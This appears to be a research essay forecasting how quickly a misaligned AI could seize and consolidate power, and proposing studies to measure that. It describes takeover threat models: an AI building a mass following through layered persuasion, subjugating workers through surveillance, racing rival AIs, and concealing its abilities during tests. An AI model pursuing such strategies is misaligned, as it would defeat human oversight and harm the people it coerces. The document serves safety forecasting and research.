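An AI that wanted to replace human workers and soldiers would need a great many robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027 and money were no obstacle, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

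Much of the delay comes from building the robot factories. A new one takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Production would then run into a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's current output would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. Wartime governments have raised production very fast, but the United States still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War.

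Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the whole effort. A more capable AI could design factories faster, find substitutes for scarce parts and keep every supplier on schedule, but it could not make concrete set a hundred times as fast. Copies of the AI could supervise every building site at once, though each copy would need chips, which also come from factories.

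Binder looks further ahead, to an economy in which AI and robots do all production work. Using American data on what each industry buys from the others, he calculates that such an economy could double its output about once a year. Starting from today's economy, however, the first doubling would take several years, because robots and the machines that make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. *The Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year, and suggests an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years.

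Binder doesn't think a few jobs that machines can't do would hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. The speed-up formula gives the same limit, since 1/(1 − p) is 20 when p is 0.95. This argument is reasonable for an economy where people want the work. In a takeover, the people who do the remaining task can refuse, and everything that depends on them would stop.

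An AI might be able to threaten people with drones well before it could replace human workers with machines. The world already makes about 16 million drones a year, and Denain and Rivière think it could make 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030. Ukraine expanded its production from small workshops without waiting for purpose-built factories.

### Keeping control while it still needs people

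The Nazis took weeks to consolidate power after gaining office, and the Bolsheviks took three years. An AI could take longer than either, because all the workers would belong to another species, a problem no human ruler faces.

In an interview with Asterisk magazine (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died, which would require it to run its own mines, power plants and chip factories. She thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance of it happening within twenty at less than 10%.

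Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots and practical knowledge. Cotra thinks that today's robots are clumsy because their software is weak, and that better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks that human hands are hard to match and that robots break down too often. He also doubts that an AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

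In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) writes in response to the interview that a true takeover requires AI to no longer need people. That is true of a takeover that ends in human extinction, but AI could subjugate people while still needing them, just as Stalin needed millions of workers who couldn't remove him.

An AI could subject people long before it became self-sufficient. Lee thinks it could direct a whole society of workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do as they were told, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests they might have to, because AI surveillance would make it easier for a ruler to check whether subordinates obey. No secret police has had enough officers to watch everyone all the time, but enough copies of an AI could do so. Running many copies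 would therefore speed up this part of consolidation more than faster thinking would.

The number of people an AI needs may matter more than whether it needs any. Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. She thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for a takeover. Lee doubts that it will fall so far before robots can do everything, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, an AI that needs something from a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine.

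A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an extremely persuasive AI would do with its power if it couldn't run a civilisation without people. The answer in the comments was that it would convince everyone AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could manage alone. In that scenario, the AI gains influence quickly and then waits years for factories. Those years would count as part of the takeover time, because people could still reverse the process until the robots were ready.

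Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on what makes a takeover irreversible. If surveillance and weapons are enough, consolidation might take months. If the AI has to become self-sufficient first, even Cotra's ten years is about as long as the Nazis and the Bolsheviks took, so the AI would save little time by not having to recruit followers.

### The argument that a weak AI would build a movement

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that these obstacles give an AI reason to recruit a mass following. In its scenario, the AI runs in one large data centre and would lose much of its ability if it moved. People would not let it build a drone factory, and any smaller attempt to acquire physical power would be visible long before the AI could defend itself. An AI that can't accept even a small risk of being shut down would rule out such attempts and instead take small steps that each win a little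 more support, until shutting it down became politically impossible.

Such a movement wouldn't need everyone to believe the same thing. The essay describes a layered message. Devoted followers would see the AI as almost a god. More practical people would see a successful partnership that brought prosperity. The most cynical would decide that the AI was going to win anyway and that they had better join early. Each group would have a reason not to correct the beliefs of the group below it.

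The author calls the argument very uncertain and concedes that it needs several conditions to hold together.

- AI stays for a long time at a level where it can sway many people but can't safely seize infrastructure.
- The AI depends on a few data centres, so people could still shut it down.
- Companies let it talk to the public on a large scale.
- No rival AI is close behind it.

In late 2025 the author scored conditions out of ten for how much they favoured the threat. AI's abilities to plan over long periods and to influence people each got three, the absence of close rivals got two, and the difficulty of imagining a general shutdown of AI got eight. The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters would now justify a higher score for influence, although the weak effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion is evidence against raising it.

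An AI that could talk to millions of people at once would not have to recruit through existing members, so its following might grow faster than any human movement's. It would still have to wait for people to argue with their families, change their habits and vote, all of which take time. The essay's argument also depends on the change being too gradual to alarm anyone.

### The deadline that rivals set

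The low score for rivals comes from an objection by Vladimir Nesov, whom the essay credits. Several AI companies are close to each other in capability, so if one company's AI could begin a takeover today, other companies' AIs could do the same within months, and some of them may pursue different goals. An AI that wants to be the only contender has to stop the others before then, and persuading the public is probably too slow. Nesov allows that persuasion could still be useful as a first stage, for example to get the AI's own company to cooperate with a faster plan, or to get governments to restrain its competitors.

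The essay's answer is that rivals may not arrive. If each improvement takes far more computing power than the last, perhaps only the owner of the largest data centre could run the best AI, and that AI could stay ahead for years. This is possible, but the essay's score of two out of ten shows how little this scenario resembled the industry at the time.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts give a rough estimate of the deadline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

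The main evidence Lifland and colleagues use is an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and guesses that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

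On these forecasts, an AI that began a takeover in December 2026 could face a far more capable successor or competitor within about thirteen months. A mass movement would be too slow to finish by then, and so would a takeover at the pace of Cortés or Nasser, who each needed more than two years. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, which would add another rival.

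The date could easily be wrong, since the same group has changed its forecasts several times this year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for AI that can replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Progress has also been slower than the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. That would give an AI up to a year and a half more, which is still less than most movements have needed.

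People could also push the deadline back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Delaying one model's initial training by six weeks, as Anthropic has decided to do, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime.

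A longer slowdown would give people more time to prepare, but also give a patient AI more time to persuade them. A comment on *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* points out that strict limits on the computing power used in training could keep AI at an intermediate level for years, the first of the essay's conditions. It adds that many companies could afford to train AI within such limits, so a patient AI would have more rivals.

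A deadline doesn't make any way of taking power faster. Suppose takeovers by persuasion take ten years on average and are equally likely to succeed in any given month. If a rival that can stop them arrives after one year, only about one attempt in ten succeeds in time. Those few would look quick because the slower attempts had failed, which is also why successful movements look quick.

The deadline also disappears if the later systems aren't rivals. A misaligned AI that does most of its company's research might pass its goals on to its successors, and systems from different companies might prefer bargaining to fighting. An AI that expected either could be patient.

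### Which history fits which conditions

The most suitable historical class depends on what the AI can do and where it starts, because these affect which step is slowest. The table matches combinations of these conditions with the class whose slowest step is most similar.

| AI capability | Starting position | Need for human labour | Rivals | Class favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, but can't safely seize infrastructure | In wide use, with no authority | High | None close behind | Mass movements |
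| About as good as human experts | Trusted inside a government or AI company | High, but existing staff follow orders | Few, and slow to react | Coups, including the time spent plotting |
| Better at strategy than its opponents | Outside, but able to make allies | High, and allies supply it | Several that don't unite | Conquests by small forces |
| Strong in business and administration | Runs services that others depend on | High, and wages pay for it | Few, or willing to trade | The East India Company |
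| Strong at hacking, weak in the physical world | Has access to many computer systems | High | Several, months behind | Cyberattacks for gaining access, and no class for keeping control |
| Far beyond human experts | Controls robots, factories and weapons | Low | None able to stop it | None |

Neither the first row nor the last describes the situation in December 2026. Several companies have AI of similar ability, so a movement that took years would probably be overtaken, and AI still needs tens of millions of people to keep it running. Coups are the closest match for an AI that people have already put to work inside an important institution. But they match the seizure of power better than what follows, because the AI would still depend on people who might stop working once they understood what it had done, whereas an army that changes sides brings its own soldiers, cooks and mechanics.

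## Evidence that could decide the question

Researchers could partly measure the conditions that determine whether movements, coups or no historical class fits an AI takeover. The table lists five kinds of evidence and the results that would favour each answer.

| What to measure | Result favouring movements | Result favouring coups | Result favouring no historical class |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long past seizures of power took, and why | Waiting for a crisis explains most of the differences | Starting position explains most of them | Nothing measured predicts new cases |
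| How officials treat AI advice | They check it, and rivals correct it | They act on it unchecked | They can no longer tell good advice from bad |
| How simulated takeovers go | The AI loses unless the public supports it | The AI wins through a few insiders | The AI wins in ways no human group could |
| How long people take to notice and undo harmful AI actions | Hours or days | Months | They can't undo them |
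| How many staff essential services need | Many, in many places | A few, in key posts | Almost none |

### A study of past seizures of power

No single study seems to have compared the speed of coups, movements and conquests. Researchers could draw a random sample of attempts to seize power, including failures, and record how many people's active help the challengers needed, what position they started from, whether a crisis they hadn't caused preceded the attempt, and how much time passed between their first deliberate step and secure control. They would look for patterns in two-thirds of the cases and use them to predict the durations in the remaining third. This check is needed because a historian with enough variables can explain any set of durations after the fact.

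If the number of supporters turned out to be the best predictor of a movement's duration, Premise 1 would be right, and the record of movements would apply only to an AI that needed as many people. If crises predicted duration better, movements would stay relevant even to an AI without followers, because it might also have to wait for a crisis. These causes could be hard to separate, since insiders usually need fewer supporters than outsiders. The most informative cases would be unusual ones, such as outsiders who won with few supporters and insiders who needed many.

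Existing datasets cover parts of this. Chenoweth and Shay recorded the number of participants in each year of a campaign, along with repression and outside support, but not the years before the campaign began. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced a dataset on who coup plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime, which comes close to recording their starting position. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) covers the leaders' ranks from 1950 to 2020. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* separates failed coups from plots that never went ahead, and gives the day each event began but not the day it ended.

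None of the coup datasets seems to record how many people the plotters needed or how long they plotted, so researchers would have to look in memoirs and court records. Failed plots may be better documented than successful ones, because prosecutors investigated them. Researchers could add data on crises from existing records of wars and recessions.

The lists are also incomplete. The Cline Center's list grew from 1,000 events to 1,161 in two updates, and 113 of the additions came from checking other researchers' lists. The centre dropped some variables in an earlier revision because its coders disagreed on them too often. Coders could also easily disagree about how many supporters a plot "needed", so at least two people should judge every case independently.

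### Trials with officials

In a trial of AI advice, officials would make a series of realistic decisions with an AI adviser that is usually right but is set up to give bad advice sometimes. Researchers would count how often the officials acted on the bad advice without checking it. Some officials would also have a rival adviser, human or AI, so that researchers could see whether the rival corrected the mistake in time. Nobody seems to have run such a trial with senior officials.

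In the closest study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answers a little over half as often as a comparison group of 702 young people from the general public. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether they thought the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

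Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' caution. But the cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in a practice round, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers.

Among ordinary people, the apparent influence of AI advice depends on how researchers measure it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 people. About three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem with an AI later said they had followed its advice, but so did 59.5% of a control group who had only discussed their hobbies. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet neither kind changed how they donated.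 A trial with officials should therefore measure their decisions rather than their opinions of the adviser.

Several experiments suggest that people don't check AI advice very well. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants moved toward the AI's treatment plans about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players in a bargaining game who asked an AI for an offer sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time, although players often ignored the AI at other points. Distrust may not be enough to protect people. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes four people who had very little trust in a chatbot's cybersecurity advice and still carried it out.

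People can also follow advice only in part. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that 81% of participants revised their pension portfolios after an AI's recommendation, and that the AI's influence is poorly described as simple acceptance or rejection. A trial should therefore include decisions that allow partial agreement, such as how large to make a budget, and decisions that don't, such as whether to sign an order.

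There is less evidence on whether rivals correct bad advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts with advice from two competing AI systems. They gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgment and divided the rest between the two systems. When one system adjusted its advice to cancel out the other's error, the forecasts improved but were still off. A rival might therefore weaken a misaligned adviser's influence without removing it.

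A trial with officials should also last for months. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more mistakes with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officials might therefore check an adviser with a long record of accuracy less carefully than a short experiment would suggest.

### Simulation exercises

In a simulation exercise, experts play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems in an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later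 in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

The players had trouble choosing a response until they knew who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They considered it very difficult to do both.

The exercise can't show how long it would take to identify the attacker, because its designers wrote the one-week gap into the script. They also decided what the AI would do and how far it had spread. To measure speed, organisers would have to give players raw evidence and time how long they took to reach a conclusion, while a separate team chose the AI's moves.

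*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports similar delays among senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. International negotiations were too slow to help. The officials also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

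The players' assumptions can largely determine what happens in a game. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which is what a study of takeover speed is supposed to find out. In two games where a player controlled the AI, people won easily when the American government led a pause in AI development, and the AI systems won easily when China tried to lead one. How persuasive an AI is in a game depends largely on what the players and the referee believe.

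Organisers can repeat a game more cheaply with AI players, but small changes to the rules can alter the result. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war in the first two versions, even after one side gained extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the models or the rules explain why other researchers found much more nuclear use. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should base policy on such games without an auditable safety case, and that for now the games should be used to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions.

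Exercises in which a team plays the AI are better at revealing overlooked obstacles than at estimating how long a takeover would take. They would be more informative if organisers ran the same scenario many times with different assumptions about persuasion, detection and rivals. If the AI team kept winning through a few insiders whatever the assumptions, that would be evidence that coups are a better reference class than political movements.

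### Detection and reversal times

Researchers would record when each harmful action by an AI happened, when someone noticed it, when people understood its cause and when they had undone the damage. If people usually undo the damage within days, an AI can't rely on quiet preparation and might need public support to stop people from shutting it down. If they usually take months, an AI inside an institution could prepare in secret, as Nasser's officers did.

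Existing measurements mostly leave out the time before anyone notices a problem. *AIR* (2026) measures how long its system for handling incidents caused by AI agents takes to recognise an incident, repair the damage and write a rule to prevent a repeat. Timing starts when an agent's action triggers a rule, so the figures exclude actions that no rule covers. Figures for ordinary security breaches often run from days to months, but according to the paper they aren't directly comparable with its own, because they cover whole breaches instead of single steps. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores how quickly an AI agent contains harm, but only from when the agent becomes aware of it.

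The incident at the UK AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of how quickly people detected unsanctioned AI actions in one real case. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, and Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026) reports that the institute published its findings on 4 August. The public learned of them within about ten days, so the institute must have noticed sooner. But these agents were being tested, which gave people a reason to examine what they did. An AI doing routine office work might get much less attention.

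Records of AI incidents, like those of cyberattacks, omit the ones nobody noticed. Planted tests would solve this. With management's consent, a security team could have an AI agent do something forbidden but harmless, such as copying a dummy file to an outside server, and then time how long the staff took to discover and reverse it. If the staff hadn't found it after 90 days, the team would at least know that detection takes longer than that. A hundred such tests in different organisations would provide a usable base rate, though only for the kinds of action the testers thought of.

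### How many people essential services need

Staffing figures for armed forces, data centres and power supply would show how close an AI is to being able to do without people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of American units that used an AI targeting system to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000, though this reduction was for only one task.

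Nobody seems to publish comparable figures for data centres or power supply. Payrolls would be a poor substitute, because a company may employ far more people than it needs to keep running for a month. A more useful measure would be how long a site keeps running when its staff stay away, which operators could measure in drills and partly infer from past strikes. If a power grid came to depend on a few dozen workers, they would matter in much the same way as the officers in a coup, but if it could run and repair itself without them, no historical seizure of power would be a close match.

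*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that people will lose control through many small decisions that each save time or money, rather than through a coup. No single decision would attract much attention, so researchers would need to collect data on these decisions every year to see the trend.

### How one result would change the odds

None of these results would be conclusive, but Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each should change a forecast:

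new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is if one reference class is right than if the other is. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a slow class, in which takeovers last ten years, and a fast class, in which they last six months. A trial then finds that officials usually act on AI advice without checking it. The forecaster thinks this result was 60% likely if the fast class is right and 20% likely if the slow class is right, so the ratio is 3. The odds become three to one in favor of the fast class, raising its probability from 50% to 75%.

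If the first clear sign comes two-thirds of the way through the takeover, as in the earlier example, people have 40 months left in the slow case and two in the fast case. Before the trial, the expected warning time was half of 40 plus half of 2, or 21 months. Afterwards it is a quarter of 40 plus three-quarters of 2, or 11.5 months. That average is a poor basis for planning because neither class predicts it. The trial result lowers the chance that a six-month response would be ready in time from 50% to 25%.

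If the officials had checked the advice instead, the chance of the fast class would have fallen to one in three, and the expected warning time would have risen to about 27 months. A second alarming trial would raise the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, but only if it provided independent evidence. Two trials with the same AI model and similar officials would provide largely the same evidence.

### What tests of current AI can't settle

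The likelihood ratios are hard to estimate, partly because the AI in a trial may be much weaker than an AI that could attempt a takeover. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues appeared in November 2025 but used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. A trial that followed officials for months would have the same problem. Officials who catch a weak adviser's mistakes might miss a stronger one's, but they might also have stronger AI to help them check, so the results could be wrong in either direction.

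Outsiders also can't study models that companies haven't released, and those may be the most capable. Governments could demand access, but without experts of their own they would still depend on the developer's assessment, as the officials in the European exercises did.

A capable AI might also hide what it can do if it suspects researchers are testing it. This would make reassuring results less informative than alarming ones. Suppose that, whichever class is right, the AI conceals its influence in half of the trials that would otherwise be alarming. An alarming result would then have a 30% chance under the fast class and 10% under the slow one, so it would still be three times as likely under the fast class. A reassuring result would have a 70% chance under the fast class and 90% under the slow one. It would lower the chance of the fast class from 50% to only about 44%, compared with 33%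 if the AI concealed nothing.

The historical study and the staffing figures avoid this problem because they don't depend on how an AI behaves in a test. Researchers could start on both without access to any AI model.
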